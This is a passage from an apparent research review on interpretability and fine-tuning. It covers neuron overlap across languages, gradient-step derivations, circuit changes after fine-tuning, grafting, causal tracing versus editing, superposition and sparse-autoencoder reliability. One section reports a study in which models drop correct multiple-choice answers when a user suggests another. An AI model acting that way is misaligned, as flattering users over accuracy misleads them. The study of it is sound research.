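Overlap between languages may partly reflect how much text in each the model was trained on. In Llama, Arabic was slightly more similar to French than to the related language Hebrew, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to the training data. A language the model handles well might share more neurons with others and also make a better bridge, even if the shared neurons don't contribute to the translation. As with soft prompts, the researchers did not train any weights.

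There are negative results too. Xu and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2024), who found that similar languages may share few neurons in the model BLOOM. Mondal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned only language-specific neurons, which respond strongly to one language and weakly to others. This was not enough to improve performance across languages, according to *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025).

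That failure isn't evidence against overlap as a predictor of transfer, because languages don't share language-specific neurons. Tezuka and Inoue found that Llama-3-8B's representations of sentences with the same meaning in different languages are most similar in the middle layers, while language-specific neurons are mostly in the first and last few layers. They propose that these neurons help convert text into the common representation and back. Training them might therefore change how the model reads and writes a language without improving the processing that languages have in common, which could explain the failure.

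Languages can also share the neurons that convert sentences into the common representation. Tezuka and Inoue scored each neuron by how far its output moves a sentence towards that representation, and selected the top 1,000 for each language, about 0.2% of the model's neurons. The Jaccard index was 0.75 between Dutch and Italian, 0.51 between Japanese and Korean, and 0.39 between Japanese and Dutch. Random sets of this size would have an index below 0.01. Even Japanese and Dutch share many of these neurons, so fine-tuning them on one language could affect the other, though the overlap alone doesn't show whether it would help or harm.

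## Does fine-tuning change the heads and neurons that a task already uses?

After fine-tuning, a task usually still uses the same attention heads, and they do much the same job as before. It is less clear whether their weights change more than other weights, because most studies find the changed parts by examining the model after training. The mathematics of a single training step gives good reason to expect active neurons to change most, but the argument is exact only for some of a neuron's weights and for the simplest kind of training.

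### What one training step does to another task

The gradient for a neuron's output vector $v_k$ is $a_k\,\delta$, where $a_k$ is the neuron's activation and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the MLP block's output. In plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, one step on an input from task A therefore changes the vector by $-\eta\, a_k^A \delta^A$. The size of this change is proportional to the neuron's activation, so the step doesn't change the output vector of a neuron with zero activation.

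Now give the model an input from task B, and assume that the step left B's activations as they were. The block's output on B changes by

$$\Delta y^B = \sum_k a_k^B\, \Delta v_k = -\eta\,\langle a^A, a^B\rangle\,\delta^A$$

where the angle brackets stand for a dot product. To first order, B's loss changes by

$$\Delta L^B \approx -\eta\,\langle a^A, a^B\rangle\,\langle \delta^A, \delta^B\rangle$$

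Training on A affects B in proportion to the activation overlap $\langle a^A, a^B\rangle$. When the overlap is positive, the alignment of the two error signals determines whether the effect helps or harms B.

For example, suppose a block has three neurons and its output has two numbers. The activations are (2, 1, 0) on task A and (1, 0, 3) on task B, so their dot product is 2. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta^A = (0.5, -1)$, the gradient step on A changes the first neuron's output vector by (−0.1, 0.2) and the second's by (−0.05, 0.1), and doesn't change the third's. On B, the first neuron's activation is 1 and the second's is 0, so the block's output changes by (−0.1, 0.2). To first order, B's loss falls by 0.08 if its error signal is (0.4, −0.2), rises by 0.08 if the signal is (−0.4, 0.2), and stays the same if it is (0.4, 0.2). The dot product of the activations is 2 in all three cases, so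 activation overlap can't show whether training on A helps or harms B.

The formula also requires a different measure of overlap from the usual ones. The Jaccard index in this example is 1/3, and it would stay 1/3 if B's activation on the first neuron were 10 instead of 1, even though the side effect would be ten times as large. Cosine similarity also discards the overall size of the activations, because it divides by the norms of the two activation vectors.

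Averaging activations over a task loses information too. If $\delta_t$ is the gradient of a task's loss at the block's output for token $t$, the effect over all tokens is

$$\Delta L^B \approx -\eta \sum_{t \in A}\sum_{s \in B} \langle a_t, a_s\rangle\,\langle \delta_t, \delta_s\rangle$$

A neuron that is highly active only on tokens with almost no error contributes almost nothing, however high its average activation.

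When the model already does B as well as it can, $\delta^B$ is zero and the first-order effect disappears. The next term in the expansion is $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\langle a^A, a^B\rangle^2\,\delta^{A\top} H\, \delta^A$, where $H$ is the curvature of B's loss. This term can't be negative at a minimum of B's loss, so training on A can only leave B unchanged or make it worse, and the damage grows with the square of the overlap. Activation overlap may therefore predict harm to skills the model has mastered better than it predicts help for skills it is still learning.

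The derivation also shows why activity and causal importance can give different forecasts. Attribution patching scores a neuron by how its activation affects the answer, which depends on $v_k \cdot \delta$. If a very active neuron's output vector is at right angles to the error signal, its attribution score is zero, but the output vector still receives a large gradient. The gradient of the neuron's input weights, however, does depend on $v_k \cdot \delta$. It equals $\sigma'(z_k)\,(v_k \cdot \delta)\,x$, where $z_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k$ is the neuron's input before the activation function. A good forecast would therefore have to treat the input and output weights separately.

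### Where the argument weakens

In models that use SiLU, few neurons have an activation of exactly zero, so nearly every output vector receives some gradient. Activations can also be negative, which can make the overlap negative and reverse the sign of the side effect.

The same derivation works for an attention head's output matrix if we replace the activations with the weighted average that the head reads. But every head reads something on every input, so no head is exempt from updates. The weights that determine where a head attends have a different gradient, which depends on how the loss would change if the head attended elsewhere.

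Adam, a common training algorithm, further weakens the link between a neuron's activation and how much it changes, and does so by a large amount, because it divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. A neuron with an activation of 0.01 has a gradient a hundred times smaller than that of a neuron with an activation of 1, but Adam can change both neurons' weights by about the same amount. If B relies heavily on the weakly active neuron, the side effect on B can be much larger than the overlap suggests. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, changes even neurons with zero activation.

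Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is another exception to the rule about silent neurons. It freezes the original weights and trains a correction $PQ$, the product of two thin matrices. Usually $Q$ starts with random values and $P$ starts at zero, and the first step changes $P$. The correction to neuron $k$'s output vector is then $P$ times column $k$ of $Q$, which is generally not zero even if the neuron was silent. The first step's effect on B depends on $\langle Qa^A, Qa^B\rangle$ instead of $\langle a^A, a^B\rangle$. When $Q$ has only a few rows, this is a noisy estimate of the true overlap.

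Fine-tuning takes many steps and usually changes many layers. Changes in early layers alter the activations in later ones, and task A's error signal shrinks as the model learns. Overlap measured in the base model therefore describes the start of training and may describe the end poorly.

### Do the same heads do the task afterwards?

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a circuit found before fine-tuning still works after it. In the task, the model reads which object is in each of seven boxes, then completes a sentence such as "Box F contains the". The paper compares Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions: Vicuna, trained on conversations; Goat, trained on arithmetic with LoRA; and FLoat, trained on the same arithmetic without LoRA.

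Path patching in Llama-7B identified a circuit of 72 attention heads. Some heads determine the position of the correct object in the list, others pass this position to the end of the prompt, and a third group, the value fetchers, attends to the object and copies it. A follow-up experiment kept only these 72 heads in each model, left the MLP blocks intact, and replaced the output of every other head with an average.

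| Model | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with Llama-7B's circuit only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% |
| Goat | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads scored about zero, so the base model's circuit remained useful. But the circuit accounted for only 7 of the 16 points Goat gained.

When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat and FLoat directly, they found a circuit of 175 heads in each and concluded that fine-tuning had added components. Summed across the four groups of heads, each circuit shares 54 heads with the original circuit, compared with about 4 expected by chance. Those 54 heads are 75% of the original circuit, so calling the new circuits approximate supersets somewhat overstates the overlap.

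The evidence that fine-tuning recruited the extra heads is also weak. The researchers started from a pool of 90 heads for Llama-7B and 200 for each arithmetic model, then removed heads that contributed little, so the size of the pool explains much of the difference. Llama-7B also scored 77% with only Goat's circuit intact, compared with its normal 66%, so at least some of the extra heads must already have been useful in the base model.

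To find the source of the improvement, the researchers gave Goat and Llama-7B the same prompt and copied the activations of selected heads from Goat into Llama-7B. Copying the value fetchers' output was enough to bring Llama-7B up to Goat's accuracy. This shows that these heads' output had improved, but not that their weights had changed, because a head also produces better output when earlier layers give it better input.

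In the same study, training on arithmetic also raised accuracy on a task that involves no arithmetic. Much of the improvement came through the heads that the second task used before training. We can't tell from this experiment whether activation overlap could have predicted the improvement, because the researchers did not measure which heads arithmetic uses.

### Tasks that the base model does badly

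Llama-7B could already track the boxes fairly well before fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that a task the model can barely do might require a larger reorganisation. They mainly used Pythia-1.4B and five kinds of mathematical problem. At first, the model correctly answered 18% of addition and subtraction problems with numbers up to 300 and 16% of number-sequence problems. Full fine-tuning raised these figures to 79% and 92%.

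The researchers applied EAP-IG to the base model and to ten later checkpoints, each time keeping the top 5% of connections (edges) between components (nodes). They then counted how many nodes and edges entered or left the circuit between consecutive checkpoints, as a share of the number in the original circuit. Edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. The changed edges were mostly in the middle layers, and new nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers. Both nodes and edges changed more slowly as accuracy improved.

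Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing components. That is plausible, and would mean that the model keeps its heads but changes their inputs. But edges change more than components partly because of how circuits are defined. A component stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so edges can enter or leave without any component changing. A tiny change in score can also move an edge across the 5% cut-off. The change rate counts every such move, even when an edge leaves and later returns. A fair comparison would subtract the change that researchers find when they repeat the search on the same model with different examples.

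Nor does a new edge show which weights moved, because a change in another layer can alter an edge's EAP-IG score.

CircuitLoRA, a training method from the same paper, uses these circuits to find the five layers whose edges changed most during fine-tuning. It then trains again from the base model, with higher-rank corrections in those layers. Across the five tasks, accuracy averaged 4 points higher than with five randomly chosen layers. Some of the gain could come from the learning rate, which CircuitLoRA set separately for the chosen layers. The method needs a fine-tuned model to choose the layers, so it can't predict which layers the first round of fine-tuning will change most.

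An experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to a forecast. For two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, they used circuits for the separate steps to choose which layers to train. The model reached 65.5%, compared with 62.3% for random layers and 67.2% for layers chosen from the circuit for the two-step task itself. Circuits from related tasks therefore gave some useful information about where to train, but this is a single comparison, and the tasks share operations by design.

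### Heads can change their effect without changing their weights

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) directly tested whether a change in behaviour comes from the weights of the heads responsible. It studied cases where a model abandons a correct multiple-choice answer because of a cue, such as a user adding "I think the answer is B". In three of five models, eight heads accounted for most of these switches. Resetting the outputs of these heads to their values without the cue restored 69 to 92% of the correct answers, while resetting random heads restored at most 8%.

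The researchers then copied the query and output weights of the relevant heads from the base model into the fine-tuned one. Query weights help determine where a head attends, and output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. Copying them hardly changed how often the model followed cues, which suggests that fine-tuning had not built the tendency into these weights. In a control experiment, copying early layers from a fine-tuned model into the base model made it follow cues more often, so the method can detect an effect.

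In a separate experiment, Gupta and colleagues compared two models before and after their final stage of reinforcement learning, which had made cues more effective. They ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the heads that attend to the suggested answer. This moved the effect of a suggested answer 61 to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. Their first controls, which used random sets of layers, were inconclusive for one model because some sets containing an important later head had effects of similar size. When they repeated the controls without that head's layer, all 20 random sets for each model moved the effect less than 30% of the way.

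Changes upstream can therefore make the heads that a behaviour depends on more influential. A researcher who ranked components by causal importance in the base model might correctly identify the heads whose effect will grow, but find that the important weight changes occurred in other components.

The training data can also look unrelated to the behaviour. After fine-tuning on about 200 general assistant examples, none of which contained cues, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B followed cues in chat format about as often as, or more often than, a model trained on 939,000 examples. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of code had about the same effect. Resetting the eight heads undid 54 to 73% of the switches after training on assistant examples and 37 to 58% after training on code. Part of the explanation is that base models rarely answer correctly in chat format, so there are few correct answers for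 a cue to change. Fine-tuning taught the format, which let an existing tendency to follow cues appear.

### Small changes on top of old processing

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) studies the same question in small models whose original skills the researchers controlled. In one experiment, they trained a model to count letters in strings from an artificial grammar, and nearly all the examples involved counting *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings that each contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could succeed by counting *a* as before and adding one.

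The fine-tuned model seems to have relied largely on the pattern, since it did well on strings that followed it and badly on those that didn't. A linear classifier could still recover the number of *a*s from the model's intermediate layers. When the learning rate for fine-tuning was low, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count *a* and reduced its ability to count *b*. Jain and colleagues call such a small, removable addition a wrapper.

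They found similar results in short-story models fine-tuned not to write plot twists. After this training, one model wrote twists in only 12% of its stories, the same rate as a model that had never seen twists in its training data. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the first model wrote them in 56% of its stories and the second in 31%, so the first had probably kept much of its old skill.

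The fine-tuned model still used its old neurons to count *a*, but a handful of others accounted for most of the change in behaviour. This complicates the idea that fine-tuning changes the neurons a task already uses. A list of the most active neurons before fine-tuning might not have included these others. The researchers found them only in the fine-tuned model, by searching for neurons whose removal improved counting *a*. At a higher learning rate, some fine-tuned models lost more of the original information, so the old processing does not always survive.

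### The weights that matter and the weights that move

A weight can move a long way during training without contributing much to the new skill. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, separated the two by grafting, which copies a small set of weights from a fine-tuned model into the base model. If $\theta_{pre}$ and $\theta_{ft}$ are the weights before and after training and $m$ is a list of ones and zeros, the grafted model is

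$$\theta_{graft} = m \odot \theta_{ft} + (1 - m) \odot \theta_{pre}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 language tasks, then trained $m$ for each task to keep as few weights as possible while preserving performance.

Grafting about 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500, retained at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on nearly every task in the main comparisons. This percentage slightly overstates how well grafting works, because random guessing also gets some answers right. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy was 88.0% after full fine-tuning and 84.7% after grafting. Random guessing would give about 50%, so grafting kept about 91% of the improvement over guessing.

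Choosing the weights that had changed most worked much worse than training $m$, especially for very small sets of weights. A correct prediction of which weights change most could therefore still miss the ones responsible for the new skill.

The training algorithm also made a large difference. When Panigrahi and colleagues used a version of Adam instead of plain gradient descent, they found a small set of weights that worked well for a single task only if they added a penalty on how far weights moved. This fits the derivation above, since Adam can move weights that have tiny gradients almost as far as the others.

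In a model trained on eight tasks together, the sets for different tasks barely overlapped, though similar tasks shared slightly more. Grafting one task's set mostly helped only that task and closely related ones. The set for MRPC helped with QQP, another paraphrase task, but the set for QQP did not help with MRPC. These comparisons resemble those between different tasks' circuits in the base model, but they require training first. The paper leaves open whether such sets can be found directly from the pretrained model.

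When the researchers started again from the base model and trained only the grafted set for QNLI, they reached 87.4%, almost as high as full fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning also leaves most weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that it changed only 5 to 30% of the weights in ten language models, across seven training algorithms. The changed weights were spread over nearly all of the weight matrices. Nearly every component therefore contains some changed weights, so we would learn very little from counting the components that changed.

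The changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict between runs with different random seeds, training data or algorithms. Something the runs shared must partly determine which weights change, probably the starting model. This is encouraging for forecasts based on that model, but it doesn't show that the weights were important to the task before fine-tuning. They might change for reasons unrelated to any task. For example, if training stores weights in a low-precision format, rounding can erase a small update to a large weight but keep the same update to a small one.

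### Locating a fact does not show where to edit it

The parts a model uses are not necessarily the best parts to change. The clearest evidence comes from a study of factual knowledge, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), in which Hase, Bansal and colleagues examined 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they used causal tracing to estimate which MLP layers carried the relevant information. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a prompt such as "Paris is located in", restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers.

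They then applied an editing method called ROME at several layers, one at a time. ROME changes one MLP weight matrix to make the model give a chosen false answer. If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, editing should have worked best at the layers where tracing had the largest effect.

Stronger tracing results did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits, the correlation between tracing and editing success was −0.13, and it was near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success across edits, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

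These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. The poor results at the last layer probably account for much of the variance that the choice of layer explains. But Hase and colleagues also report correlations near zero for other editing methods, including fine-tuning with Adam. Tracing did predict success in a variant of the task designed to resemble tracing, in which the model had to recover the true answer from a noisy prompt. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

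Editing differs from ordinary fine-tuning, however, because an editor chooses a layer and forces the change to happen there. Success at nearly every layer shows that many layers can produce the new answer. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all of these layers at once, and the gradients determine how much each one changes. The study therefore shows that causal tracing is a poor guide to where a change can be made, but it does not establish where fine-tuning will make it. Editing one fact is also a much smaller job than learning a task from thousands of examples.

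The result still undermines the common inference that the neurons ranked highest by causal tracing are also those where training has the most effect. Causal tracing measures how activations contribute to the model's current answer, whereas the effect of training also depends on the error signal for the new answer. As the derivation showed, the two quantities can rank the same neurons differently.

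### Testing the prediction directly

The table separates what each study measured in the original model from what it could measure only after changing it.

| Study | Measured before the change | Measured only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | The 72-head circuit | Its performance in fine-tuned models, and the larger circuits |
| Wang and colleagues | The original circuit | The edges and layers that changed most |
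| Gupta and colleagues | Heads' attention and original weights | The effect of restoring old weights or swapping attention |
| Jain and colleagues | The skill that the model had learned | The few neurons whose removal restored it |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | The original weights | The small sets that carry the new skill |
| Hase and colleagues | The tracing effect for each fact and layer | The success of each edit |

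None of these studies ranks heads or neurons by their use in the base model and then compares that ranking with how far ordinary fine-tuning moves their weights. Leng and Xiong trained only the neurons they had selected, so their experiments don't provide this comparison.

A direct test would need several tasks, including some that the base model does well and some that it does badly. Before any training, the researchers would rank every neuron and head in three ways: by activation, by attribution patching, and by the size of the gradient for its weights on a sample of the training data. With these rankings fixed, they would fine-tune all of the model's weights on each task with several random seeds. Repeating this with plain gradient descent, Adam and LoRA would show how much of the prediction still holds under conditions where the derivation fails.

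After training, the researchers would measure changes in weights, activations and causal role separately. They should measure each weight's change relative to its original size, or large weights could dominate the comparison. To judge whether the predicted units matter, they could copy only those units' new weights into the base model and measure how much of the improvement from fine-tuning this recovers. The same number of randomly chosen units from the same layers would provide a lower bound, and the best set found after training would provide an upper bound.

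The results of *Does Localization Inform Editing?* show why the analysis must include simpler predictors. Fine-tuning might change middle layers more than early ones on every task, and it might change general-purpose neurons whatever the training data. A task's own ranking of heads and neurons would therefore have to predict the changes better than rankings based on layer, on activity in ordinary text, and on an unrelated task in the same format. Comparing two training runs with different seeds would set an upper limit on prediction accuracy, since measurements of the base model can't be expected to predict differences that come from chance.

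Researchers could use the same runs to test side effects. For each pair of tasks, they would record how training on A changed the loss on B, then check how well that change was predicted by activation overlap alone and by the full formula, which also includes the alignment of the error signals. If the formula predicted the size and direction of the change but overlap predicted only its size, that would support the derivation. If neither predicted the change better than the layers and the type of task did, the first training step would not reliably predict the rest of training. Computing the error signals requires labelled examples and a backward pass for both tasks, but this would still take much less compute than fine-tuning a model for every pair.

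## What does overlap mean when one neuron serves unrelated functions?

Two tasks can share a neuron and have nothing else in common, because one neuron may serve several unrelated functions. Counting shared neurons can also miss something both tasks use, if many neurons each contribute only a little to it. Counting shared SAE features has versions of both problems. Overlap between unrelated tasks can still matter for fine-tuning, because training a neuron changes it for every function it serves.

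### More features than neurons

One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes that such polysemantic neurons result from superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the language of a text, that has its own direction in the space of neuron activations. An SAE feature is an estimate of one of these directions and may not match it.

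A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A model can use these extra directions, but they cause some interference, where one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This does little harm when features are sparse, meaning each is active on few inputs, because two features that interfere will then rarely be active together.

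Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. They caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) points out that a network that computes in superposition must have polysemantic neurons. But a network can also have polysemantic neurons without superposition. For example, a network with two features and two neurons can have them because its features don't line up with individual neurons.

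Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the idea with three colours in two dimensions. If we treat the dimensions as two neurons, the directions are

$$\text{red} = (1,\ 0), \qquad \text{green} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad \text{blue} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

which are 120 degrees apart. To read a colour back, a later layer can take the dot product of the activations with that colour's direction. If only red is active, at strength 1, the results are 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the others. Setting negative results to zero leaves red alone.

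This works only if few colours are active at once. A dark red, with red at a third of full strength and no green or blue, gives the activations (0.33, 0). Salmon, with red at full strength and green and blue at two thirds, gives the same activations. If at most two colours can be active together, salmon can't occur and the ambiguity disappears.

### False overlap and hidden overlap

Suppose task A uses only the green feature and task B uses only the blue one. Both tasks change the activations of both neurons, so counting neurons with nonzero activations gives a Jaccard index of 1, the same score as for two tasks that both use green. The overlap between A and B is false in that they share no feature. The full activations distinguish the tasks, since the cosine similarity between green and blue is −0.5.

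A rule that counts only positive activations would assign neuron 1 to red, neuron 2 to green and none to blue, so task B would seem to use no neurons.

A threshold can also hide overlap. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 and the model spreads it evenly over 100 neurons, giving each an activation of 0.1. Two tasks use this feature, and each also activates one neuron of its own at 0.8. If the threshold is 0.5, each task's set contains only its own neuron, and the Jaccard index is 0. The cosine similarity of the full activations is 0.61, because it includes the 100 small activations the tasks share.

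Li and Subramani found that few neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next, and they mention superposition as a possible reason. Even within a single task, two examples could use the same feature but select different neurons. If the feature's neurons all score near the cut-off, small differences between examples would determine which ones are selected.

Comparison with unrelated tasks corrects for the average amount of false overlap, but it can't show which pairs of tasks have more than average. It also doesn't correct for hidden overlap, which makes related tasks look unrelated.

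### Why a false overlap can still matter for fine-tuning

A gradient step changes an active neuron's output vector regardless of which feature activated the neuron. If a neuron responds to both Korean text and citations, training on Korean text will change what the neuron adds to the residual stream when the model processes a citation.

These side effects can cancel across neurons. Suppose a block's two neurons have activations of (2, 1) on task A and (1, −2) on task B. The tasks share both neurons, but the dot product of their activations is $2 \times 1 + 1 \times (-2) = 0$. By the formula for a single training step, training the neurons' output vectors on A with plain gradient descent would leave the block's output on B unchanged. Features that are nearly perpendicular, as in superposition, would similarly have little effect on each other.

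Under other kinds of training, the two terms can fail to cancel. Adam's first step changes every weight by about the same amount, as if A's activations were (1, 1). The dot product with B's activations is then −1, and the side effect returns. Training only the first neuron also causes a side effect, because the product of the two activations on that neuron is 2 and no second term cancels it. Methods that fine-tune a small selection of neurons could therefore cause side effects that training the whole block would avoid.

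Sharing a polysemantic neuron is therefore poor evidence that two tasks use a common method, but training on one task can still affect the other through that neuron. The same is true of the core units that every task shares.

### Splitting and absorption

An ideal sparse autoencoder for the colour example would have one entry per colour, which would remove the false overlap between green and blue. But in real dictionaries, a general feature such as "mathematics" tends to divide into narrower ones such as "algebra" and "geometry" as the dictionary grows. Researchers call this feature splitting.

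Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied feature splitting with a simple task, naming the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". A classifier using both features was clearly better at detecting the letter than one using only the more predictive feature. If one task's text is mostly lowercase and another's is in capitals, the tasks could activate different features for the same concept and appear not to share it.

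Absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE, one feature seemed to detect words starting with "S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of cases found, was 0.81 out of 1. Yet the feature did not activate on the word "short". A different feature, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead and supplied the information about the first letter.

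To show this, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to find the direction that represents "starts with S". The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main feature normally was on the words that activated it, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Setting the "short" feature to zero affected the model's preference for the right letter far more than setting any other feature to zero. When the researchers first removed the feature's component along the "starts with S" direction, setting the rest to zero no longer had a significant effect.

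The loss function used to train SAEs encourages absorption. Suppose a general feature is present whenever a specific one is, as "starts with S" is whenever the word is "short". Let $p_{11}$ be the share of inputs that have both, $p_{10}$ the share that have only the general feature, and $\delta$ the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues prove that in a simple SAE the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, while the average sparsity penalty, before its weight $\lambda$, is

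$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

If both features are present on 5% of inputs and only the general one on 20%, full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25, because "short" then activates one dictionary entry instead of two.

The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had released. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the main feature does not activate at all and one other feature has a dominant effect.

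Absorption can cause both kinds of error in task comparisons. Spelling "short" and spelling "sun" both require the "starts with S" direction, but they may activate different features. Conversely, a spelling task and a task about people's heights could both activate the "short" feature, the first because of the word's initial letter and the second because of its meaning.

### Features that are active on most text

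SAE features are supposed to activate rarely, but some are active on 10 to 50% of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a feature dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. If a feature were active on 30% of tokens at random, it would be active at least once in 99.9% of 20-token prompts. A rule that counts a feature if it is active on any token would therefore put this one in nearly every task's set.

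Dense features often represent something real. Sun and colleagues removed the part of Gemma 2 2B's activations that the dense features span at one layer, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense features. Removing an equally large set of ordinary features did not have this effect. Some dense features track a token's position in a sentence or paragraph, others track parts of speech, and one pair tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token. This information is useful for almost any text, so these features are general-purpose units.

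Many dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. SAE activations can't be negative, so the dictionary needs two entries to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Two tasks could depend on the same quantity but activate opposite members of the pair, which would hide the overlap.

A dense feature may also mean different things in different texts. One pair of dense features in Gemma 2 2B seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues increased one member of such a pair while the model wrote a continuation, then asked a second language model which member's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs that worked best, the second model could not decide in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53 to 80% when they came from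 other texts. These features may have a general meaning that is hard to describe. If they don't, two tasks could share a feature without sharing any content.

### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can contain different features if their weights start from different random values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in another and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. Two SAEs shared 30% of their features for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, and 42% for Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 each. When they compared nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the others.

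Some of the unmatched features had clear descriptions that predicted their activity well, so a feature that is easy to describe may still be missing from another dictionary.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature recurs. They call a feature stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it has one in at most 5%. They count two features as a match if their decoder directions alone are similar, which is a looser rule than Paulo and Belrose's. The table compares three types of SAE with similar numbers of active features.

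| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

ReLU dictionaries are the most reproducible but reconstruct the activations least accurately. In the TopK dictionaries, removing unstable features affected reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. So, on average, ignoring them removes little useful information from a task comparison.

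A researcher can still compute the overlap between two tasks by recording both with the same SAE, but an SAE trained from another seed might give a different answer. The safest check is to repeat the comparison with several independently trained SAEs. Gemma Scope alone isn't enough for this check, because every SAE in it started from the same seed, as its developers told Paulo and Belrose.

### Massive activations

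Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models the most important features were less reproducible than features chosen at random. They ranked features' importance by how much worse the model predicted text when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

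The cause is a few extremely large values that many models produce at particular tokens, often the first one. These massive activations are associated with attention sinks, and they can put between 70 and 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer's activations along a single direction, the first principal component. A TopK SAE can reconstruct this component with one feature that points along it or with many that point partly along it, and the loss doesn't favour either solution. Different runs therefore build the component from different sets of features, which Delisle and Tan call tiles.

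Each tile also points partly in other directions, and in the full set these parts can cancel. Removing one tile upsets the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, even though the tile may represent nothing by itself. In four models, removing only the part of each top-50 feature's contribution outside the main component caused 88 to 100% of the damage from removing the whole feature. Measuring effects by intervention usually excludes irrelevant units, but in this case it can select them.

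Delisle and Tan's results suggest how false overlap could arise, although their study did not compare tasks. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in three of their models pointed at least slightly along the main component. If every prompt begins with such a token, two unrelated tasks will share dozens of active features before the model processes any text about either task.

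The problem depends on the model and the SAE. In Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, where the main component accounts for less of the variance, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred. With ReLU SAEs, at least 95% of the top 50 recurred in every model tested. For existing dictionaries, researchers can exclude features that point even slightly along the main component. This removed less than 4% of features and raised the top-50 rate to between 77.5% and 96%. Training a new SAE with the component removed gave similar rates in the affected models. Neither fix makes the whole dictionary reproducible. With the component removed, between 44% and 68% of all features recurred.

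Massive activations can also hide how much an SAE leaves out. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main component. If two tasks share processing in the part an SAE misses, comparing SAE features can't detect it.

### Partial remedies

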